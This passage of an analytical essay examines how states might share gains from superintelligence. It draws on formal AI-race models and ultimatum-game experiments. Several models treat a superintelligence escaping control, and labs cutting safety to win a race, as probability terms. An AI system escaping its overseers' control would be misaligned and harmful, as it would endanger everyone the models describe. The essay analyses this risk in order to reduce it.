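Tyssedal is studying conflicts over who gets positional goods, and in 2026 he published *The Mirage of Abundance: Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk*. His account of these goods helps explain why AI could not end scarcity altogether. Other things might also become scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their money on goods and services they value because a human provided them. If he is right, populous countries would still have something to sell to a country whose AI could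 make everything else.

Some disputes about rank have no solution that satisfies everyone. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) gives the example of the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its second-highest-paid singer. An opera house could not satisfy two singers who both demanded this, even if it doubled everyone's fees. Political leaders can also care intensely about ranking first. Plutarch writes that Julius Caesar, passing through a small barbarian village, said he would rather be first there than second in Rome.

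Drexler accepts that people's concern with status limits his argument, but he thinks great abundance would reduce the problem. Everyone could have a high standard of living while the rich stayed proportionately richer. In his talk, he imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He also points out that some wants can be fully satisfied, and that people can share information without losing any of it.

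This reply is quite persuasive where everyone would be content to keep their current rank. A treaty could in principle divide the growth in proportion to what each state already owns, but that would not satisfy a rising power that wanted to overtake the leader, or a leader that wanted to pull further ahead. Drexler predicts that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. He is probably right about the resources, but a government might still want to control the sea because of the shipping that crosses it, or because it had told its citizens for decades that the sea was theirs.

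The more a party cares about rank, the weaker the argument becomes. Suppose that B can stop the transition for everyone and keep today's equal division. If B cares only about its own resources, it should accept anything above 0.05% of the enlarged total, which equals what it has now. If it also cares about the ratio of its resources to A's, and halving this ratio is as bad as halving its own resources, it needs 2.2%. It would then be 44 times richer than today and 44 times poorer than A. If the ratio matters three times as much to B as its own resources, it needs 13%, and if it matters ten times as much, 34%. These weights are invented, but they show that a concern with relative gains can raise the necessary share several hundredfold without making a deal impossible. Without growth, B would need half in every case, so Drexler is right that abundance helps. But people in experiments have refused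 shares much larger than 2%, which suggests that abundance may not help enough.

### Power and security

Drexler recognises that people fear coercion and also care about rank. He says they mind others having great resources and security because those who have them tend to use them at everyone else's expense. He calls the desire for power over others "problematic" for his argument. Abundance offers no obvious remedy for that desire, since one party can dominate only if another submits.

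Fear might be easier to deal with than the desire to dominate. Military strength fits well with the philosopher Devon Cass's description of positional goods as those whose value to their owner depends partly on how much others have. Missiles and drones aren't positional goods in Hirsch's sense, because their supply isn't fixed. But if both sides' forces grow a thousandfold, neither is any safer, and if one side's forces grow much faster, the other is in more danger than before, however well its citizens live.

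Drexler answers that defence could become so effective that unequal resources would no longer matter. In his talk, he describes the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive weapons look aggressive to the other, leading to an arms race. Weapons that were useless for attack would offer a way out. In the essay, he goes further and claims that stable defence is possible even when resources are unequal, so that one party's wealth "need not threaten the security of another".

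Much of the argument depends on this claim, but Drexler doesn't argue for it fully. He says that the subject is beyond the scope of the essay and needs more investigation. Defence would need a very large advantage over attack. If each side in the 0.04% example spent the same proportion of its resources on its forces, the weaker state could hold out only if defence cost less than about 1/2,500 as much as the attack it had to stop. With a division of 90 to 10, defence would need to cost less than a ninth as much. A more equal division thus makes defence much easier, which gives even a government with no interest in status a reason to care about shares.

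Nuclear weapons are the best existing example of what Drexler has in mind. But they work by threatening enormous destruction, and they leave a state's lesser interests exposed. A purely defensive technology would be better in both respects, but it would have to be in place before the balance of power shifted.

Drexler's argument affects behaviour only if leaders expect enormous growth, and he said in 2018 that serious policymakers could not discuss that prospect. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats draft agreements in advance, so that governments could turn to them when events discredited their usual assumptions. But the RAND researchers think that belief in explosive growth is also one of the conditions that make a preventive attack most likely. Drexler's argument therefore requires leaders to expect the growth without also expecting a decisive military advantage.

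### Wants without a limit

Using logarithms assumes that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last, which isn't true of everything people want. Forethought points out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or might want to collect as many galaxies as possible. A person with moral or religious ideals could also want unlimited resources, to create as many happy lives or places of worship as possible. A party that values resources in this way would be very hard to deter. If A did, it would gain 499.5 from half of the 1,000 and 899.5 from 90%, so grabbing would be worthwhile at up to a 44% chance of failure. This figure would hardly change even if failure meant total destruction, because A would lose only the 0.5 it has today.

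Such wants could become more important as people grow richer, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend what is left on these, though they may seem too exotic to matter to a government in 2026. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes Forethought's essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that if humanity survives, the future may well be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Someone who judges a division against that best feasible future, rather than against the present as Drexler does, will still think nearly all the possible value is left to fight for.

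However, parties with different values can sometimes both get most of what they want. The philosophy paper *Moral Trade* describes a hypothetical deal between Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fighting poverty. Each thinks the deal makes the world better. The paper calls this kind of exchange moral trade. Forethought imagines a much larger case, in which one group turns the Milky Way into a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while another uses all the other reachable galaxies to create as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups get nearly everything they want, although their shares are very unequal.

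This works because the groups want different things. Forethought is much less hopeful about parties that want unlimited amounts of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who want to devote the universe to the worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Rival governments could be in this position if each wanted its own political system to prevail everywhere.

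The ability to bargain also makes extortion possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is then worse off than if he had never met her. Forethought thinks superintelligence might allow contracts that nobody could break, which would make trade easier. Alice could presumably use the same technology to make her threat believable.

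Timing matters for much the same reason as in Drexler's argument. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, such as a comfortable life. Once they were very rich, they would be bargaining over their remaining wants, which would be harder to satisfy under any division. This favours an early agreement, but it would have to keep binding governments after their wants had changed.

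## Models of the race: when restraint serves each side

A state that expects too little from the transition can attack, but it can also try to win by building AI faster and with fewer precautions. Several formal models describe when states or companies would hold back instead. In most of them, restraint depends partly on what the loser gets, so the models offer another way to estimate how large a share would be enough.

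### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but when µ is low a team can get well ahead by choosing less safety.

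A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A team could have a high *e* without hating its rivals, because losers get nothing.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), and they take full precautions if that value is 1 or more.

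With two teams and µ = 1, reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. With five teams, the same reduction lowers it only from 80% to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Sharing the prize also lowers it. If the winner keeps two-thirds and the loser gets a third, losing is half as good as winning, so *e* is 0.5. If every doubling of resources is worth the same, as Drexler assumes, a much smaller share would be enough. With thousandfold growth, giving the loser a tenth of the total would bring *e* below 0.3, even if a disaster were no worse than staying as poor as today. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by letting teams decide whether to promise to share the prize.

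However, the fall to zero depends on ignorance. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

If every team's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety until its closest rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If the two are almost level, the stronger team takes hardly any precautions, even at low enmity. A guaranteed share therefore helps least when both sides know the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team, such as a government, would prefer a disaster for everyone to a rival's victory.

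### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, but races if it expects the other to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that the same race can be either. In its model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. They have equal chances of coming first if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of misuse, conflict or losing control of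 the AI.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose that the prize is worth 10, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 1. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the winner keeps everything, the payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first in each pair:

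| Loser gets nothing | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by racing whatever country 2 does, and the same is true for country 2. So both race and get 4 each, although they would get 5 each if both held back.

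Now suppose that the winner must give the loser 3 of the 10:

| Loser gets 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 5, 5 | 3.2, 4.8 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4.8, 3.2 | 4, 4 |

A country that races while the other holds back now gets 4.8, less than the 5 it would get if both held back. Neither country has a reason to race first, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. With these numbers, the change happens once the loser's share exceeds 25%.

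The share does not end the race by itself, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. At a 30% share, each country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. At a 40% share, more than 40% sure is enough, and with an equal split, any chance is enough. A larger share can therefore make up for weaker verification. But if each country thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the winner won't hand over the share, a promised 30% is worth less than 25%, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

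These percentages depend on how the cost of racing compares with the prize. If *c* were 0.1, the loser would need 47.5%. If *c* were above 2, the countries would be in a trust dilemma even if the loser got nothing.

### How good it would be to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma even without any sharing. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should not want to race, but they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

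If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could avoid this by keeping the project secret, but the large data centres it needs would be hard to hide. A rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn to control the system. If the United States won, the few people in charge of a system that can defeat any foreign army could also use it at home, which might end American democracy.

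Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back always best and contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think even quite poor verification would be enough.

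In another example from the same paper, however, the United States believes that its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state with these beliefs would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back.

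The required confidence rises from 11% to over 90% mainly because winning is worth more in the second example. In the first, a state that wins alone is barely better off than in a mutual race. In the second, it gets a good outcome nine times out of ten. The second example leaves out war and the end of democracy, the dangers that make victory so unattractive in the main argument. A government that took those dangers lightly would not see its situation as a trust dilemma.

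The second example also shows how guarantees to the loser could make restraint the better choice. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If guarantees made a Chinese victory less than about 44% as bad as extinction, the United States would do better to hold back, even with a 20% chance that China would go ahead.

Nobody knows how much winning would be worth. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to tasks where it was cheaper or better than the alternatives. If that is right, *A* − *B* is smaller than racers assume and restraint is easier. Fearon's doubts that AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent have the same implication. Both arguments also weaken the case for a preventive attack, on which part of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning depends,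 but the danger of losing control would remain.

### How bad it would be to lose control

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad loss of control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve each state's interests. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both sides by *C*, which can be greater than 1. Each state can pause, which carries no risk in the model, or race, which carries a 15% risk of loss of control if it wins.

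A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The term σ measures how much luck matters compared with capability. It is meant to capture uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't, because somebody always wins in the model.

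If the states are level, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes all, a mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, meaning that loss of control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, this threshold falls to 0.8. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if *C* exceeded 8.9, or 5.9 if the loser keeps 30%. Between the lower and upper thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma, where each would pause if it expected the other to pause but race if it expected the other to race.

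According to the formula, a pause is harder to sustain when one state is ahead. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader is then willing to pause, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader waits. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If *C* is 1, two equal states will stick to a pause as long as losing is worth at least 23% as much as winning, but the laggard in this example will do so only if losing is worth at least 56% as much. As in the bargaining model of preventive war, the state that is falling behind is harder to satisfy, and an agreement that treats both sides alike may offer it too little.

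Roussel and colleagues support the 15% with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. That is evidence about opinion rather than a measurement of the risk. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and to the AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but the model requires leaders to think loss of control at least comparable in size to the benefits of victory, and a government can sign a declaration without thinking that. (Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.)

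Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe would not make states hold back at all. If a rival is going to deploy its AI anyway, a state suffers the same catastrophe whether it comes first or second. The loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it races for the prize as if the danger did not exist. The same is true in the right-hand column of the payoff tables above, where country 1 loses 1 to the catastrophe whatever it does.

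*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the payoffs in Tan's kind of race. The first side to deploy expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, where *V* is the prize, *S* the loser's share of it, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* each side's loss in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of building. The second expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. Going first is better than going second once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). *D* doesn't affect this threshold because it lowers both payoffs equally. But the first to deploy expects a net gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

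If *I* is 1, *D* is 10, π is 0.5 and the loser gets nothing, this region runs from a prize of 2 to a prize of 12. Sharing makes players wait for a larger prize before rushing, and a share of 45% closes the region. A worse catastrophe raises the required share towards 50%. In the RAND model, by contrast, a higher cost of racing reduces the share the loser needs.

Tan explains the difference by timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still decide whether to race, and so can avoid the danger by holding back together. Tan's players are already racing, and neither can avoid the danger by waiting. Both models could therefore be right about different stages. Fear of catastrophe would encourage restraint early on, but not once each side is convinced that the other won't stop. Tan's conclusion is too strong if a rival might still stop, or if the rival's AI would be less safe than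 one's own.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies rather than states and tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. In his example, three competing labs get from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Each lab races partly for the prize and partly because the others bear most of the danger it creates. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. But he chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race as fast as he had assumed, so these percentages are not evidence of how much real labs care about winning.

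### The chance of catching a cheat

The risk of detection can deter cheating even when the loser is guaranteed no share, as in the first payoff table. If both countries have promised to hold back, one that secretly races gets 6 if its rival doesn't notice. If the rival notices in time to race as well, both get 4. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the promise if the chance of detection is above 50%. Guaranteeing the loser 10% would lower that threshold to 37.5%. Detection that came too late to restore even odds would deter much less.

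Detection can do more to deter racing when the countries choose repeatedly. In a second version of the RAND model, they choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. They can agree to hold back until one of them is seen racing, and then to race in every later round. Suppose a round without AGI brings each country 1 if both hold back and 0.8 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 1.2. Added to the first payoff table, these earnings keep both countries from racing as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 50%. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the threat of punishment to deter them.

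Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant, but note that it may rise as the technology advances. An agreement could then hold for years and fail near the end, when failure would be most dangerous. Governments that foresaw this would have less reason to keep to the agreement earlier.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. One plausible reason is that a country that sabotages its rival early benefits in every later round, whereas the rival can match a country that merely speeds up. Conditions for cooperation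 appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

The models also seem to conflict on whether rivals should know more about each other. In the Armstrong model, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose model Gan summarises, find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results differ because Armstrong's teams have no agreement to police and use what they learn only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. Each state in an agreement needs to know whether the other is keeping it, and inspectors could perhaps check this without revealing exactly who is ahead.

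The chance that inspectors would catch a secret project is as uncertain as the value of winning or the risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman expect the size of the data centres to reveal it, but they concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. The chance of detection would then fall, and the loser's share would have to rise to compensate.

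## Laboratory experiments on refusing unfair offers

The players in all these models accept any offer that leaves them better off than refusing, even if the other side keeps nearly everything. Economists and psychologists have spent more than forty years testing whether real people behave like this, mostly with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money provided by the experimenter. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses the split, and if they refuse, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

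### What people offer and refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first such experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The economist Armin Falk reports in his lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, that the 21 proposers offered 37% of the sum on average and that seven of them offered half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers, which left both players in those pairs with nothing.

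Thousands of later experiments have produced much the same pattern. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money, and responders nearly always accept. When offers drop below 20%, the acceptance rate quickly falls towards zero. Given how often people refuse low offers, a proposer can expect to make the most money by offering around 40% or half.

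Proposers may offer this much out of generosity or fear of refusal. The dictator game helps separate the two, because the second player has to take whatever the first, the dictator, gives. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites an earlier review in which dictators gave away 28% of the stake on average and 36% of them gave nothing. Some people do give out of generosity, but a good part of what responders receive seems to depend on their power to refuse. Most states would be closer to the second player in a dictator game.

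Anthropologists and economists have also run the ultimatum game in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, a whaling people in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, some people refused offers of more than half. People often played the game much as they dealt with each other in everyday life. A government might likewise worry about what it would owe in return for a generous share of a rival's AI wealth.

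### What it costs to be behind

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a simple model of these refusals. They assume that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they will give up some of their own money to make an outcome more equal. If a player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the player's satisfaction is

*x* − *a* × (the amount by which *y* exceeds *x*) − *b* × (the amount by which *x* exceeds *y*).

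The weight *a* measures how much the player minds being behind, and *b* measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is never larger than *a*, since most people mind being behind more. A proposer whose *b* is above 0.5 offers half even when there is no threat of refusal.

Suppose the proposer offers the responder a share *s* that is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Refusing is worth 0, because both players get nothing and neither is behind. The responder therefore refuses any share below *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

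The same weight also says how much damage to a richer player would make it worthwhile to give up a dollar:

| Weight *a* on being behind | Lowest share accepted | Damage to the richer player that justifies giving up $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.04% | about $2,500 |
| 0.1 | 8% | $11 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $3 |
| 1 | 33% | $2 |
| 4 | 44% | $1.25 |

The first row shows the 0.04% share that seemed enough to prevent war when only material gains counted. A responder would accept so little only if they were almost indifferent to the gap. In the laboratory, responders often refuse offers of 20%, which implies that those who refuse give the gap a weight of at least a third.

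The threshold does not depend on the size of the sum, which counts against Drexler's argument about abundance. If the state that can stop the transition and keep today's equal division has a weight of 0.5, growth lowers the share it needs from half towards 25%. Even a millionfold increase can't lower that share below 25%, because the gap between the two sides grows as fast as the gains.

This result depends on the assumption that satisfaction falls by the same amount for every extra dollar of inequality. Fehr and Schmidt admit that this may not be fully realistic, but they chose it because it explains the results of a surprising number of experiments. Most of those experiments involved small sums.

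### A year's income

Many people would refuse 1% of ten dollars, but they seem much less likely to refuse 1% of ten million. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. They ran their experiment in Indian villages, where they could afford to offer sums that were large relative to local incomes. The sums to be divided ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. The largest was slightly more than an average year's income in the area, according to a later paper, *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*

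In earlier experiments with large sums, proposers rarely made low offers, so there was little evidence about who would refuse them. Andersen and colleagues therefore gave proposers a message explaining that the rational choice was the lowest possible positive offer. With this message, almost all the offers were below 30% of the sum.

At the highest stakes, responders refused only one offer in 24, even though proposers offered a smaller percentage than at lower stakes, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games*, a 2015 blog post about the experiment. But when the sum to be divided was about a month's income, responders still refused more than a quarter of offers.

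This is the best evidence that large gains can overcome resentment, and it counts against a fixed threshold of 25%. But it rests on only 24 offers, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Even a rate of one in 24 is much less reassuring when a refusal could start a war than when it costs two people some money. If five states each independently had a one in 24 chance of refusing, there would be a 19% chance that at least one refused.

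Other experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *High Stakes and Acceptance Behavior in Ultimatum Bargaining*, a fiftyfold increase in the sum lowered the smallest percentage that responders said they would accept. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used sums worth three months' spending by the average participant in Indonesia, and at first reported that responders were just as willing to refuse a given percentage as at low stakes. The published version reports instead that they became more willing to accept, so the first conclusion was probably never very secure. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, surveyed the field and found no clear overall result, though they thought that very large sums might be needed to make behaviour match standard theory.

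Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that raising the stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game. This is consistent with the Indian result, because their analysis covers what proposers offer, not what responders refuse. Proposers may not want to risk a refusal when the sum is large. In the dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse, higher stakes made people give away a slightly smaller percentage, and the effect was larger where the stakes differed more. For states with no power to refuse, this is discouraging because it suggests that a leader's generosity will not grow in proportion to the prize.

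One possible explanation for why refusals might disappear as the sum grows comes from the economist Matthew Rabin's model of fairness, in which the satisfaction people can get from punishing unkindness is limited but the satisfaction they can get from money is not. Suppose a responder would give up at most one month's income to punish a greedy proposer. This person would refuse 20% of a sum worth four months' income but accept 20% of a sum worth six. If the sum were worth 10,000 months' income, they would accept any share above 0.01%.

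Rabin's assumption and Fehr and Schmidt's therefore lead to very different conclusions about superintelligence, and the experiment in India favours Rabin's. But the villagers were only dividing money. A proposer who kept 16,000 rupees gained no military power and no say over how the responder would live. If resentment partly reflects fear of what the richer side will do with its wealth, there is no obvious reason for it to stop growing once the sums reach a month's income.

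### Insults and excuses

The model also ignores why an offer is low. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave proposers only two possible splits to choose from. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, while the alternative varied:

| The proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
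| 2–8 | 27% |
| None, since both options were 8–2 | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

The responder gets 2 points in every row, so a person who cared only about the final division would behave the same way each time. But people refused far more often when the proposer had passed over an equal split. The 18% who refused when the proposer had no alternative presumably disliked the inequality itself.

A state that owned superintelligence would be in the first row. It could choose almost any division, so other governments would know that a tiny share was deliberate. This is a problem for Bostrom and colleagues' "epsilon-magnanimity", because a tiny gift from a very rich state may look like contempt. A leading state might do better to make a binding commitment to share early, while sharing is still a visible sacrifice.

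The leader would probably reply that it had earned the larger share by building the technology. Laboratory subjects naturally treat half as fair, because they start as equals and chance decides who will be the proposer. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles instead, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and typically offered about a third. In another experiment, people who had earned the proposer's role by doing better in a quiz also offered less. However, *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three further experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, that failed to reproduce lower offers from proposers who had earned their role. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether winners feel entitled to more, and even if they do, losers may not agree. States also have many more standards of fairness to argue about, including population, present wealth and past contributions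 to science.

### Who can spoil the deal

Fairness matters much less when responders compete. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, one proposer made an offer to several responders, and the experimenters chose one at random from those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

These responders may still have cared about fairness. A responder who refuses when somebody else will accept gives up the money without preventing the inequality. In the model, a lone responder who has an *a* of 1 and doesn't mind being ahead would insist on at least 33%. Nine such responders can hold out for at most 9%, and only if they all refuse anything lower. If even one of them would accept any offer, however small, the others can't hold out for any share.

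Competition between proposers helps the responder. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers bid for the agreement of one responder, and in every country the responder was getting the whole sum within about six rounds. A small state with cheap electricity might do well for the same reason if both the United States and China wanted it for their data centres.

Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only if none of the competitors can punish the monopolist by destroying some of the gains. A nuclear power, or a state that could cripple a large share of chip production, keeps that ability whatever the others accept. The 25% threshold is therefore a reason to worry about a handful of states, but it gives the rest very little bargaining power unless they can act together.

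### Cabinets and machines

Governments usually make such decisions in groups, and groups seem to refuse less. Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) had teams of three play the ultimatum game against other teams. The teams kept more than individuals did as proposers and were willing to accept less as responders. A cabinet might also be more willing than an individual to accept a low offer. But the teams were deciding about their own money and did not have to defend the result, whereas a cabinet may fall if voters think it accepted too little. Surveys of the public are more direct evidence of how voters would react.

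States may also use AI systems to negotiate. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, had versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play several games, including the ultimatum game. Where the chatbots differed from people, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. But Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected once, a rule that would end an arms agreement after a single false alarm.

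GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much more capable systems have since replaced it, so these results are a poor guide to how a negotiating system would behave now. The instructions might also matter more than the model. A government could tell its system to refuse any share below 30% and let its rivals inspect the instruction. This would help it in bargaining by making its threat to refuse more believable. But if two governments did this with minimum shares that added up to more than 100%, their systems could not reach a deal.

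### Paying to destroy

Some people will give up money to make others poorer even when, unlike in the ultimatum game, there is no offer to refuse. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let players spend some of their own winnings to destroy other players' money, with nothing to gain, and most did. They destroyed more of the money of richer players. Many, particularly those who had been treated less well in the experiment, seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had.

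This is closer to sabotage than the ultimatum game is, and it shows why sabotage might tempt a government that would never go to war over its share. A responder who refuses 20 units out of 100 destroys the proposer's 80, which is only four for each unit given up. If a cyberattack could destroy 20 units of a rival's gains for every unit the attacker lost, then in Fehr and Schmidt's model a weight of just over 0.05 on having less than the rival would be enough to make the attack worthwhile. Players in the laboratory did not have to fear retaliation, though, and a government would have to include it in its expected losses.

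War has the opposite effect on the calculation, because it puts at risk what each side already has, including lives and homes. In these experiments, responders who refused an offer lost nothing they had before the game. If refusing also makes each player lose an amount *L*, measured as a fraction of the prize, the lowest acceptable share is (*a* − *L*)/(1 + 2*a*). For a responder with a weight of 0.5, that share falls from 25% to 20% if *L* is 0.1, and to zero if *L* is 0.5.

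Refusal is also less attractive when it would leave the responder with less than the proposer. If the proposer would keep half of the prize after a refusal and the responder would get nothing, the threshold for the same responder is 12.5%, because refusing no longer makes the two equal. A state that doubts it can stop a rival's programme should settle for less than one that is sure it can, even if both are equally resentful.

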